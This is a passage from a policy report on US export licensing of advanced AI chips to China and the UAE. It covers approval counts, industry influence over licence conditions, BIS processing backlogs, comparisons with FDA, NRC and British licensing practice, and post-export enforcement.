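CNAS estimated in January that the 50 per cent cap would let China buy about 890,000 H200-equivalents, a measure that counts a more powerful chip as more than one H200. It assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 per cent of them to US customers, so China could buy 2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000. AMD's MI325X accounted for the rest.

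BIS's total of 879,868 is a count of chips, so it can't be compared directly with the second figure. An MI325X has about 1.32 times the TPP of an H200, so CNAS's estimate for AMD of about 41,000 H200-equivalents comes to roughly 31,000 actual chips. The two caps together therefore allow about 881,000 chips, almost exactly the number BIS had approved.

The match may be a coincidence. If Nvidia had really sold 2.2 million H200s, the cap for that chip alone would have been 935,000. The cap also applies to each chip separately, and the published totals do not show how many of the approved chips were AMD's. But if the match is not a coincidence, officials approved sales until they reached the limit and used their judgement mainly to decide who would get the chips. BIS could settle the question by publishing the US sales figures it used to calculate the cap.

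### Why few of the chips reached China

A licence permits a shipment but does not require one. In Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement confirmed that no H200s had been sold to China by late February. Outlook India reports that about ten companies had clearance by May but had still not received any chips. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "very few shipments" of H200s and equivalent chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post.

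Beijing was apparently the main obstacle at first. CNAS reports that Chinese customs officers told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary and discussed exemptions for research and universities. Beijing did not publish a ban, so it could loosen or tighten the restriction without announcing it. By July it was reportedly letting Alibaba, DeepSeek and others buy the chips, according to a policy brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

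A Chinese buyer thus needed approval from two governments with different aims. BIS was supposed to keep the chips from military users, while Beijing wanted demand for Chinese chips to keep growing without starving its AI companies of computing power. The low number of deliveries in the first half of 2026 is therefore weak evidence of whether American officials had been careful.

Sales then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of the number approved. Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with US licences. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that entries in the committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". If Nvidia and Beijing both changed their minds, many more chips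 could be shipped under existing licences, unless BIS revoked them.

### How Chinese buyers helped to edit the conditions

Each licence has its own conditions in addition to the published criteria. Teter told the House committee that in early 2026 he received a draft of these conditions from Kessler and passed it to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The companies sent edits, and Teter combined them into a single position. He then presented that position, at Kessler's request, on a call with officials from several US departments.

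This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the majority rather than the transcript. But Teter was under oath, and the majority belongs to the president's party, so it had no obvious partisan reason to embarrass the administration.

A report by the news site Semafor, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), also describes a January call. According to people with access to a detailed account of the call, Teter told more than a dozen officials that he had been in a meeting with President Trump about the exports and that the president wanted them to go fast. The draft conditions would have required sellers to know a buyer's cloud customers before shipping, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer.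 Nvidia wanted the vetting threshold raised to tens of thousands of chips.

BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies, that conditions often change for legitimate business reasons, and that four departments approve the final text. This is a reasonable defence of consultation in general, since a buyer may know that a condition is unworkable and so would protect nobody. But Nvidia was objecting to conditions on buyers and remote users, and in those areas officials already relied most on the companies' word. A buyer of 20,000 chips would have needed vetting under the draft but might have escaped it under Nvidia's proposal.

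The final conditions are not public, so it's unclear how many of the edits officials accepted. Teter's testimony shows that the companies had access to the drafting. The committee claimed in its heading that they "helped write" the conditions, which is accurate only if officials adopted their wording.

Teter also used his access to ask about an investigation. He told the committee that he spoke to Kessler in 2025 about Megaspeed, a customer suspected of smuggling chips, and that Kessler directed him to the relevant enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing case. Commerce denies that Kessler ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia. On this evidence, a well-connected company reached the right officials within days, but they apparently did not share information about the case.

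### Pressure to approve quickly

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Citing the same report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. These are allegations, since neither the sources' names nor any internal messages are public.

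Nvidia says the review took more than half a year, which suggests it wasn't rushed. Both accounts could be true if the applications waited for months and then moved quickly. Overruling an agency is also lawful under the normal dispute process. A record of which departments objected, whether they appealed and what happened would be much more informative than the speed of the decision.

Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* cites a Bloomberg report that Kessler insisted on examining nearly every licence application himself. This makes the allegation more serious, because a company then needs to persuade only one official, and staff who disagree with him know that he will see their recommendation. His review could also protect the process against a careless reviewer.

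### Gifts, lobbying and hired access

Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had given $25 million to the president's White House ballroom project before it received approval to sell the H200, according to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The magazine is hostile to Trump and was relaying a closed interview. According to Meeks, Teter said Trump had personally negotiated the government's share of the sales with Huang. Even if these accounts of the testimony are accurate, they don't prove that Trump approved the chips because of the gift.

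The administration also had a policy reason. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said that Trump saw less risk in the H200 because Huawei already sold AI systems with comparable performance. FDD argues that the H200 is far more advanced than any competing Chinese chip. Both claims can be true, because Huawei can link many weaker chips into one powerful system. But Huawei could make relatively few chips. CNAS expected China to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half the number that BIS approved for import. The sales would therefore have added a great deal to China's supply even if the products were similar.

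Companies also spent money on lobbying. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Teter helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association to keep the industry's ability to sell to China. The campaign and the ballroom gift together cost $35.5 million, or about 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's H200 revenue from China in a single quarter. The comparison is rough because both amounts served more than one purpose, but it fits the earlier point that a dominant company can compete for a licence by spending far less than the licence is worth.

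A smaller applicant without a friend in the White House can hire a lawyer or lobbyist who already knows the officials. The applicant may be paying for expertise as well as access, since an adviser who used to work at BIS may just write better applications. In 2012 the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the two by studying Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. The lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 per cent when that senator left office. They knew as much as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. The study measured fees, not decisions, so it does not show that the connection got clients what they wanted.

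The effect of hiring an official's former colleague is hard to study in export licensing because BIS's letters on individual applications are confidential. An applicant who makes such a hire may win approval because the sale is safe. To judge whether the hire mattered, outsiders would need to know how similar applicants without that adviser had done.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The allegations of favour involving the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are the most serious, because the sums are much larger than Nvidia's gift and went to a business linked to the president's family.

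- January 2025: Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family helped to found. The Wall Street Journal revealed the agreement a year later.
- Early May 2025: World Liberty announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon chairs, would use its digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.
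- Mid-May 2025: The United States and the UAE announced an agreement on AI that reportedly allowed the country up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About a fifth were for G42, an AI company that Tahnoon also chairs.
- November 2025: The Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

The investments and the authorisation for G42 are well documented. The allegation is that the investments helped to bring about the authorisation. The New York Times investigated the two agreements of May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. World Liberty denied that the investment in the company had any connection to chips, and Trump said he had not known about the investment.

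Washington might have favoured the UAE for other reasons. The country has money and electricity for large data centres, and US officials of both parties had been trying to draw G42 away from Chinese suppliers. Commerce gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance as G42 on the same day, which suggests a regional policy. But Saudi Arabia is a poor comparison, because the Trump family's property business has partners there too.

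There is a conflict of interest even if nobody made a bargain. An official who reviewed G42's application knew, or could later learn, that G42's chairman had invested a large sum in a business owned by the president's family. That knowledge could influence the official's recommendation without anyone giving an order, and the file would not show it.

### A controlled experiment in Delhi

None of the cases so far can show what would have happened without the money or the connection. An experiment on driving licences in Delhi did show this, by randomly varying how badly applicants wanted a licence and how well they could drive. The International Finance Corporation, an arm of the World Bank, followed 822 men through the process between October 2004 and April 2005. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, describe three groups:

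- The bonus group could earn a large payment by obtaining a licence within 31 days, one day more than the legal minimum of 30.
- The lesson group received free driving lessons at the start.
- The comparison group received neither incentive.

After the men obtained their licences, the researchers gave them a surprise independent driving test. In the bonus group, 69 per cent failed, meaning they knew so little about operating a car that the examiner refused to take them on the road.

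The bonus group was about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to get a licence, and got it about 40 per cent faster. Better driving helped much less, and in the 2006 draft the lesson group was not significantly more likely than the comparison group to get a licence. The summary of the version published in 2007, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, reports that both the bonus and lesson groups were more likely to get licences, but that the bonus group was more likely to get them without being able to drive.

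Most applicants hired agents, who guided them through the office and apparently paid the officials. Participants spent an average of about 1,130 rupees on a licence that officially cost 450. Only 12 per cent of those who used an agent took the official driving test, compared with nearly everyone who applied without one. About 35 per cent of the men who took the test at the start failed, and good drivers failed as often as bad ones. Bertrand and colleagues think officials failed people arbitrarily to push them towards agents.

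The researchers then had actors approach the agents with different problems. Agents were willing to get a licence for an actor who could not drive, and charged him no more than anyone else. They were much more likely to turn away an actor who lacked proof of age or address, and almost none could shorten the 30-day wait. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that agents could get round the rules that supervisors had no way to check. A supervisor can ask to see a birth certificate months later, but can't easily check whether someone could drive on the day of the test.

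Among the H200 conditions, laboratory results and sales volumes resemble proof of age, because an auditor can check them again. The screening of buyers and remote users resembles the driving test, because it is supposed to prevent the harm and is also where a favour would be hardest to detect. This is a reason to audit the screening files first if the aim is to find favouritism.

The comparison with Delhi has limits. There is no public evidence that BIS's licensing staff take bribes. Four departments review an important chip sale, whereas a single office in Delhi could issue a licence. The Delhi officials also dealt with thousands of ordinary applicants, while BIS dealt with two companies that Congress and the press were watching closely. The pollution inspectors in Gujarat used their discretion well, but they were choosing which plants to inspect. Licensing officials control something that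 applicants want and might pay for, so their position is closer to that of the officials in Delhi.

The Delhi experiment also bears on the allegation that Kessler hurried his staff. The harm there came from skipping the test, and an applicant who skipped the queue but took a proper test would have been as safe as one who waited. An investigator should therefore ask which checks BIS's reviewers had finished when they approved each H200 licence.

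### Reasons, contact logs and recusal

BIS has to give a company its reasons before refusing a licence, but the public sees no reasons for approvals. BIS could publish a short statement naming the evidence that satisfied each condition. For Tencent, it would have to explain why a company on the Pentagon's list was an acceptable buyer. Officials could hold back intelligence and trade secrets. With only 21 applications, the extra work would be small. Reviewers might paste in the same paragraph each time, but requiring them to answer any department's written objection would make that harder.

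A contact log would list who approached officials about an application, when, and what they asked for. Existing law covers only part of this. US lobbying reports list the agencies a lobbyist contacted but not the individual officials, and someone who spends less than 20 per cent of their time for a client on lobbying does not have to register. In many proceedings at the FCC, the spectrum regulator, a company that meets officials privately has to file a summary of what it said, usually within two working days, and competitors can read it. BIS could keep similar summaries confidential at first but give them to the other reviewing departments immediately. Reviewers at Defense would then have known that Chinese buyers were editing the draft conditions, and could have asked to see the edits.

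Contact logs include only what someone records, so an official can hide a conversation by having it over dinner and leaving it out. But if the meeting is later discovered, the missing entry is useful evidence, because the official has to explain the omission as well as the meeting.

Recusal means that an official with a personal interest leaves a decision to someone else. US ethics rules already require officials to stay out of a specific case for a year after leaving an employer that is a party or represents one, unless they get permission. BIS could lengthen that period for chip licences and publish each recusal, so that a company would gain less access by hiring an official's old firm. These changes would not address the president's conflict of interest over the UAE, because the main federal conflict-of-interest law exempts him, and a subordinate who recuses himself only passes the decision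 to another subordinate under the president's influence. Only a limit on the president's family businesses, or a decision by people he does not control, would address that conflict directly.

According to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026), a House committee approved a bill in January 2026 that would let lawmakers review exports of advanced AI chips as they review arms sales. This would involve people who do not answer to the president, but lawmakers can be lobbied too. The $10.5 million campaign that CBS News describes targeted federal lawmakers.

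### Delayed disclosure

Publishing decisions some months after they are made would protect a company's plans during negotiations and still let outsiders check for patterns. BIS has disclosed licensing data before. It gave the House committee data on licences for Chinese companies on the Entity List, and issued a statement to accompany their release in March 2023. In July 2024 it released totals itself, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). Of 3,934 such applications from 2018 to 2023, it had approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned the other 1,293, worth $545 billion.

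BIS approved 67 per cent of the applications by number but only 38 per cent by value, so either figure alone would have been misleading. The unapproved group also combines outright refusals with applications that BIS returned without judging the sale. A useful data release has to separate the two and list each application.

The November 2026 release had more detail, but it depended on one politician, Mast, who published the figures. The chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee can ask Commerce for applications, approvals, conditions and the supporting evidence, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks. Whether the public sees any of it then depends on politics.

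A fixed schedule would be fairer. BIS could publish every decision on advanced chips six months after making it, with the buyer, the quantity sought and approved, the time taken and each department's recommendation. Nvidia and AMD would learn more about each other's customers, which would hurt both companies. The harm to national security seems smaller, because the Chinese buyers already know what BIS approved and can tell their government.

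### Data that would separate risk from influence

Researchers would need three facts about each application: how risky the sale looked before the decision, who contacted officials about it, and what BIS decided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BIS approves 90 per cent of low-risk sales whether or not a company's executives have met a senior official. It approves 20 per cent of high-risk sales without such a meeting and 50 per cent with one. That gap of 30 percentage points would suggest that the meetings influenced decisions, because it would be close to zero if approval depended only on risk.

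Even that gap could have an innocent cause. Executives might use a meeting to supply facts that make a sale look safer, or ask for meetings only about sales they expect to win. Companies may also lobby hardest for their weakest applications, which would lower the approval rate of those who lobby and hide some of their influence. Staff who do not take part in the meetings therefore have to score the risk beforehand.

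BIS could get better evidence by sending a random sample of files to a second panel that knows nothing about the contacts. The panel would need to know the buyer, because most of the risk depends on who the buyer is. It would often guess the seller too, since Nvidia makes the H200. But it would not know that the president wanted the sale to go quickly. If the panel refused many sales that BIS had approved, and most of those involved high-level contacts, favouritism would be a likely explanation.

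The 21 applications in the committee's records are too few for any of these statistics. Investigators could instead compare the draft conditions that Kessler sent to Teter with the final licences, and mark which changes the Chinese buyers had asked for and which departments had agreed to them.

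## Whether the licensing office can keep up with applications

The 21 chip applications in the committee's records are a tiny part of BIS's work. In 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications, for items ranging from firearms to supercomputers, while losing experienced staff. Exporters lose harmless sales when applications wait too long, and officials who hurry to clear a backlog may approve a sale they should have stopped.

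### The official record

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, in an average of 38 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. It approved 85 per cent, returned 13 per cent without action and denied 2 per cent. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 60 days for calendar 2024 and 62 days for calendar 2025, when BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications than in fiscal 2023. So most of the slowdown came before President Trump took office in January 2025.

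BIS defends the 2025 figure on the grounds that 62 days is well under the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews late in the year. A rough calculation suggests the shutdown could easily account for the two-day increase since 2024. Suppose 5,000 applications were pending when it began and all work stopped for 43 days. At 84 new applications a day, another 3,600 would have arrived during the shutdown, each delayed by about half that time on average. The total delay comes to roughly 290,000 days, or nearly ten days for each application processed that year. Reviews slowed rather than stopped, so the true effect was probably smaller.

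Staffing helps explain the earlier slowdown. GAO found that Export Administration, the branch of BIS that handles applications and writes the rules, had 217 posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. The number of applications processed rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023, from about 114 per post to 174.

Congress increased BIS's total funding by 52 per cent after inflation in those years, but GAO found that more than half of the new posts went to an office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains, and most of the rest to enforcement. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, similarly complained that the budget for its core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, according to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024). BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, so it could not show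 Congress how many licensing officers it needed.

By April 2026 the licensing branch had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Those who left included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. BIS's budget rose 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they did their jobs, and that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July.

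### What exporters report

Exporters describe much longer waits. In the CSIS survey of early 2026, 56 per cent of firms reported average reviews of over 180 days, a third reported over 300 days, and only 22 per cent reported an average within the 90-day limit. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a survey in July 2026 and also received 31 responses. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 66 per cent of respondents had had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent for one to two years.

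These answers and BIS's average can both be accurate. Companies with a grievance are more likely to fill in a survey about delays, as CSIS warns. The two surveys also asked different questions. CSIS asked each firm for its average, while a company could truthfully tell the Business Council that it had a licence pending for over a year if 1 of its 200 applications had taken that long.

The respondents to the CSIS survey also export different things from BIS's typical applicant. About two-thirds of the firms make semiconductors or work in that industry, and 77 per cent of respondents named China as a primary market. But nearly half of the applications BIS processed in fiscal 2023 were for firearms or for military items, such as aircraft parts, whose licensing it had taken over from the State Department. BIS approved 92 per cent of the applications for the military items, and the leading buyers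 were in Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom.

Applications for exports to China took longer even before the recent slowdown. Estevez told Congress that they averaged about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all applications, according to the South China Morning Post. In the CSIS survey, the median was 210 days for firms that listed China as a primary market and 135 days for the others, but there were only seven others. The overall average of 62 days that BIS reported is consistent with much longer waits for some applications. It would result, for example, if a tenth of applications took 250 days and the rest took 41.

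BIS's average also leaves out pending applications. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, decides 900 of them in 30 days each and sets the other 100 aside. Its average for the year is 30 days. If it decides those 100 the following year, after 400 days each, and another 900 in 30 days each, its average rises to 67 days, so the office looks slower in the year it clears its backlog.

Returned applications can also make the average wait look shorter than it is. If BIS returns an application after 60 days and approves the resubmitted version 60 days after receiving it, its procedure counts two applications of 60 days each, though the exporter waited at least 120. The average also excludes the wait for an official classification, which some exporters need before they know whether to apply. Those requests took an average of 201 days in fiscal 2023.

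Transport Topics reports that members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which collected the figures, waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK. That is twice BIS's overall average for 2023, and exports to China don't explain it. The person familiar with BIS's operations replied that these were not routine sales, because chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist.

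The surveys are good evidence that some chip and China applications wait far beyond the legal limit, but they don't reliably measure how many do.

### How many applications are waiting

Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, gives a rough estimate of the backlog. If applications arrive at a steady rate, the average number pending equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one takes. On the official figures, BIS had about 3,950 applications pending at any time in 2023 (37,943 ÷ 365 × 38) and 5,180 in 2025 (30,500 ÷ 365 × 62). The backlog was therefore about 31 per cent larger in 2025, although BIS handled fewer applications.

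Estimating the backlog requires the number of applications received, but BIS's annual figures count those it processed. The two are the same only if the backlog is stable. One of Bloomberg's sources said that applications fell by 15 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while others said that processing fell by about 25 per cent, which suggests that the backlog was growing. A 25 per cent fall would mean that BIS processed about 40,700 applications in 2024. If it also received that many in 2024, it received about 34,600 in 2025 and processed about 4,100 fewer than that. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from different unnamed people, but the true backlog at the end of 2025 could have been much larger than 5,180.

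In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed. Monthly totals for both would show whether the office was keeping up.

An office can fall behind even when it has enough staff for an average week. Applications arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so a team can be idle one week and overwhelmed the next, and it can't save the idle hours for later. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to a decision is 1 / (*c* − *a*), where *c* is the number of applications the team can decide each week and *a* is the number that arrive. For a team that can decide ten a week:

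| New applications a week | Average weeks to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10 |

A real licensing office has several teams and stages, so its waits will differ from these numbers, but they rise in the same way. With nine applications arriving a week, a team that loses only 5 per cent of its capacity will take twice as long. If it loses more than 10 per cent, arrivals exceed capacity and the backlog grows until somebody intervenes.

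An expert on firearms can't simply take over a semiconductor application, so a shortage of semiconductor specialists could cause long delays for chip exporters even while the average for all goods stayed under 90 days. Firms told CSIS that BIS lacked staff with enough knowledge of semiconductors and that applications waited a long time before BIS assigned them to anyone.

The November 2026 rule will increase this team's workload. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to work out whether any current arrangements will need a licence within the 90-day transition period. Many data centres may therefore apply at about the same time, which would strain the office more than the same number of applications spread over a year.

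### Delays that more staff would not cure

Some applications wait because senior officials have not decided what the policy should be. Several firms told CSIS that their applications, mainly for China, seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage until BIS's leaders issued internal guidance. Hiring more engineers would not speed up these applications, because the engineers have already finished reviewing them.

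BIS has also stopped whole categories of work. Transport Topics reported that licensing officers were told to suspend all processing soon after Trump took office, and that the pause was still in effect in March 2025. In October 2023 the previous administration stopped issuing most licences for firearms exports to private buyers while it reviewed its policy, and it did not finish the review until the following spring. Firearms made up 16 per cent of applications in fiscal 2023, so this pause may account for part of the higher average in 2024.

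A pause in licensing can be reasonable when the government is about to tighten a rule, because approving sales under the old rule may let through the goods the new one is supposed to stop. But applicants need to know that there is a pause and roughly how long it will last. CSIS found that some firms had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications, an expense smaller companies may not be able to afford.

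Jeffrey Kessler's insistence on reviewing nearly every licence himself may also cause delays. BIS processes about 122 applications per working day, so spending five minutes on each would take him ten hours. According to Transport Topics, he has a computer system that speeds up the checks and lets him block any licence, so he presumably passes most at a glance. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that when the industry complains to Kessler about delays, he tells companies to call him to get a licence approved. This can help only the companies that have his number.

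The person familiar with BIS's operations agreed that the administration had taken more control over the work but denied that this had caused a backlog. According to people familiar with his remarks, Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause and that BIS's statistics showed no change in the issuing of licences. Some of the staff groaned. Neither side has published figures that would settle the dispute.

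The most useful figures would show where each application is waiting. A long wait before a licensing officer picks it up suggests a staff shortage, while a long wait after the officer has signed off suggests that someone more senior is holding it. H.R. 8289, a House bill summarised by Congress Docket, would make BIS report this every quarter, with categories including applications received, on hold, referred to another department and signed off by a licensing officer. BIS would also have to give median processing times and explain why any application had been pending for 90 days or more. The bill would require a decision within 90 days, but if BIS missed that deadline, it would only have to send the applicant a status update by day 120.

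### Fees and deadlines for medicines

A licensing office can pay for more reviewers by charging applicants. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and in return the agency has promised to meet targets for how quickly it reviews new drugs. A company now pays more than $4 million for a full application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. A levy on sales, by contrast, would raise money only if officials approved the application.

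The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA was promising decisions on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The fees and the targets began at the same time, so this record can't show how much each sped up reviews.

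The targets may have made drug approvals less safe. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline as for those approved at other times. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

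The FDA rejected the finding. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and FDA staff later challenged the study's data in the journal that published it. Another possible explanation is that drugs with doubtful evidence take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. These drugs might have caused more problems even if officials had taken another six months.

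Carpenter and his colleagues argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would be just as efficient without the added risk, according to Psychiatric Times. For chip licences, the study is a reason not to impose a stricter deadline on an office that has just lost a fifth of its licensing staff. BIS could repeat the test on its own decisions by checking whether licences it approved just before a deadline led to diversion more often than the rest.

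A small application fee could pay for more licensing staff. If an officer costs $200,000 a year including overheads, 50 more would cost $10 million, or about $330 for each of 2025's applications. A thousand AI chips can cost $30 million, so the fee would be negligible for any serious buyer. Congress would first have to repeal the legal ban on application fees. It could instead fund the officers directly, since $10 million is about 5 per cent of the $191 million that BIS received in 2024.

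### Hourly fees for nuclear licences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges applicants by the hour, at a standard rate of $318 in fiscal 2025. At this rate, a 20-hour review of a chip application would cost $6,360, and a 100,000-hour reactor review would cost $31.8 million. Hourly billing makes companies with complicated projects pay for the work they cause and gives them a reason to submit complete applications.

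The disadvantage is that the applicant pays for the regulator's delays without knowing the final bill in advance. A start-up may run out of money while officials ask more questions. The Commission has little financial reason to hurry, though it doesn't simply profit from delay, since Congress sets its budget and the fees repay most of it. In 2024 Congress told the Commission to charge developers of advanced reactors less, and their rate for fiscal 2026 started at $148.

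Flat fees seem better for chip exports, where there are many similar applications and most take little time. Hourly fees would suit training licences better. A regulator might receive only a few dozen applications a year for these, some would need far more work than others, and the applicants could afford the fees.

### Published processing times in Britain

Britain publishes its licensing times every quarter, along with its targets and its reasons for missing them. The Export Control Joint Unit aims to finish 70 per cent of standard applications within 20 working days and 99 per cent within 60. In the first quarter of 2026, it finished 66 and 92 per cent within those limits on its new computer system, with a median of 16 days, according to its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). On the old system, which it is phasing out, the figures were 55 and 78 per cent.

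British exporters can see that about one in twelve applications on the new system took longer than 60 working days, or about 84 calendar days, which is close to the American limit of 90. American exporters can't tell how many applications were late because they have only BIS's average processing time, which could be 62 days whether the share was 5 per cent or 25 per cent.

The British figures don't prove that Britain is better at licensing. It made 10,921 decisions on standard licences in 2025, about a third of BIS's total, and its exporters sell different goods. The processing times also include applications that companies withdrew or that turned out not to need a licence. Like BIS's average, they cover only closed cases, so an application that has waited two years does not appear until it is closed.

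The unit publishes its targets but has still missed them. It blames more complicated cases, new sanctions and a change of computer system, which meant officials had to run the old and new systems together while helping exporters learn the new one. BIS could face similar delays, because it is also trying to modernise its technology and has fewer people to spare. But officials who report missing their targets have to explain why, and companies can plan around an honest estimate of the wait, even a long one.

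### Taking cases out of the queue

An office can also shorten its queue by spending less time on easy cases, and BIS's record suggests that most cases are easy. In fiscal 2023 its intelligence unit supplied information on 629 applications, and disagreements between departments sent 614 to the Operating Committee. Each group was less than 2 per cent of the total. The office could sort applications on arrival, giving a quick check to a repeat order from a known Japanese buyer and a long one to an application from an unfamiliar data centre in Malaysia.

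Smugglers could learn what a routine application looks like and copy it. Officials can reduce this risk by giving a random share of routine cases a full review and by keeping some of the sorting criteria secret. Applicants also need some guidance to submit files that officials can sort quickly, and BIS may be making its own work harder by providing less of it. Powers (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. BIS says, however, that it answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before, though some may have come from companies asking what had happened to their applications.

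Delegation would help with cases waiting for a senior signature. CSIS recommends letting career staff decide routine and low-risk applications so leaders can concentrate on sensitive ones. If only disputed cases went to Kessler, he would have two or three files to read each working day at the 2023 rate, instead of 122. The White House sees his closer control as an end to "rubberstamping", and elected governments are entitled to direct policy. But Kessler could direct policy by writing down which kinds of sale must come to him and leaving the rest to his staff.

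General licences and licence exceptions reduce BIS's workload by exempting whole groups of sales from individual review. American companies exported $18.2 billion of goods under exceptions in fiscal 2023, more than twice the $8.5 billion they exported under individual licences. Approving particular buyers in advance has helped much less, since shipments to these "validated end users" totalled only $686 million in the 16 years to 2023.

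Britain also issues open licences, which let one exporter make many shipments over several years. The unit has to consider each of these more carefully, and aims to finish only 60 per cent of them within 60 working days. Open licences work well if the buyer is stable and the goods are familiar. They are less suitable for AI chips, because a data centre can change its customers in a week and officials would not get another chance to refuse. BIS has moved in the opposite direction on chips. In November 2026 it abolished both the exception for small orders and the advance clearance of data centres.

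The most drastic remedy is to treat a missed deadline as approval. BIS already treats silence from the other departments as no objection. Applying the same rule to BIS itself would put strong pressure on officials, but they could avoid it by returning applications without action or by refusing any they had no time to read. The rule would also approve some sales that officials would have stopped. If 1,000 applications were overdue and officials would have refused 2 per cent of them, the rate in 2023, 20 such sales would go ahead. The real number would probably be higher, because doubtful cases take longest.

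Approval by default is reasonable only where a mistaken approval would do little harm, such as for a small repeat order from an ally whose next shipment BIS could still block. For large orders of AI chips, a missed deadline should send the application to another official who must decide. The current rules do this in theory by sending unresolved cases to the President after 90 days. If a tenth of 2025's applications had taken that long, the President would have received about 12 a day, so sending them to a deputy with the authority to approve or refuse them would be more practical.

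## Whether licence conditions can be enforced after export

Even after a quick and careful licensing decision, US officials rely on the buyer to follow the licence's conditions. Once the chips are abroad, officials can enforce those conditions only if they can find out where the chips are, who owns them and who is using them. A buyer can break the rules on any one of these while complying with the rules on the other two.

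Suppose a Malaysian data centre has a licence for 2,000 chips, on condition that they stay at one address and serve only local customers. The operator could secretly send 500 of them to China. It could also leave the chips where they are and either sell the whole business to a Chinese company or rent the chips over the internet to a customer in Shanghai. Renting them out would change nothing visible in the building.

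| What officials need to know | What an inspector can see | What only records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The chips and their serial numbers on the day of the visit | Where the chips were the rest of the time |
| Owner | The name on the door | Who holds the shares and voting rights |
| Remote users | Very little | Who signed the contracts, who paid and who logged in |

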